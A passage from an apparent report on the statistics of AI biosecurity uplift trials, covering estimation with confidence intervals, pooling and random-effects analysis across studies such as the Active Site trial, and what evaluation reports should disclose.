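A third group would stop sorting results into significant and non-significant. Hoenig and Heisey think a good analysis should identify which effect sizes the data support and which they don't. Readers who disagree about which errors are more harmful can all use the same estimate and interval. A developer worried about misuse can plan for the upper end of the interval, and a company deciding whether to rely on an oversight method can plan for the lower end.

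Supporters of estimation also want to combine studies, because estimation alone does not make a small trial precise. If a second trial identical to Active Site's produced the same result, the combined interval would run from about 0.34 to 1.84 and exclude a doubling. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) extends equivalence testing to combined estimates, so researchers could set a limit that no single trial was large enough to test.

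The usual method of pooling weights each study by the inverse of its estimate's variance. It assumes that all the studies measure the same effect, which the existing uplift studies do not. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, AI multiplied the odds of a correct written answer by about 4.2. In the Active Site trial, the odds ratio for completing the core laboratory tasks was 0.78, with an interval from about 0.2 to 3.0. Pooling these two results would give the written study almost 90% of the weight and produce an odds ratio of about 3.4. That is above the laboratory trial's entire interval, so it would be useless for predicting laboratory work.

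The two laboratory trials also differ, though pooling them seems more natural. The Los Alamos pilot had a risk ratio of 3 on first attempts, and combining it with Active Site's 0.79 gives about 1.2, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.5. The pilot gets nearly a third of the weight despite having a fifteenth of the participants, because success was much more common on its easier task. The trials used different models, and experts helped participants in only one.

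Researchers can allow for such differences with a random-effects analysis, which treats each study's true effect as a draw from a wider distribution. The number of studies then limits the precision of the pooled average, just as the number of participants does within a study when AI helps some people more than others. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. With four studies, the 95% interval for the average would span at least 0.6 to 1.6 times the estimate, and the effect in a new setting could differ from the average by a factor of 2.7 in either direction. Four studies are far too few to estimate that standard deviation well.

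Pooling is therefore most defensible for repeated trials with the same tasks, the same kind of participants and the same rules. Even then, a repeat with newer models tests a different treatment, so the results are better plotted as a trend than averaged. The control arms are easier to combine, and each repeat would improve the estimate of how often novices succeed without AI. The standard deviation of scores and the correlation between one person's results on different tasks should also carry over to new trials better than the uplift does. But control conditions can also change. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that search engines and websites now contain so much AI output that researchers may have to restrict what the control arm can use.

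### What reports should disclose

Readers cannot make these calculations if a report leaves out the numbers. STREAM's 28 criteria apply to benchmark tests of models, but it also gives preliminary advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. It recommends that researchers state what a study does and does not have the power to show, how they recruited participants, and how they defined terms such as "novice". They should also report any training in AI, the models and safeguards in use, and the steps they took to stop the control arm from using AI.

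*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers report the mean, standard deviation and number of people in each arm, which are enough to calculate a confidence interval or include the study in a pooled analysis. They should also report how many people they excluded and why, and give results with and without those people. Before the study, they should name a single primary outcome, the smallest effect that would matter and the smallest effect the study could reliably detect.

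The planned effect size shows whether researchers were counting on a large effect. Hong and colleagues were, and they report enough for readers to redo the power calculation with the actual control rate. At that rate, their one-sided test had 80% power only if AI raised completion to about 20%, or three times the control rate. Readers cannot make the same check on a developer's report that gives an average and an undefined "±".

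One of STREAM's benchmark criteria is that developers should state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. This would be just as useful for uplift trials, where the score that rules out danger is the limit in a non-inferiority test.

Some details could help an attacker. STREAM recommends that developers share those with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Sample sizes, standard deviations and exclusions will rarely help an attacker.
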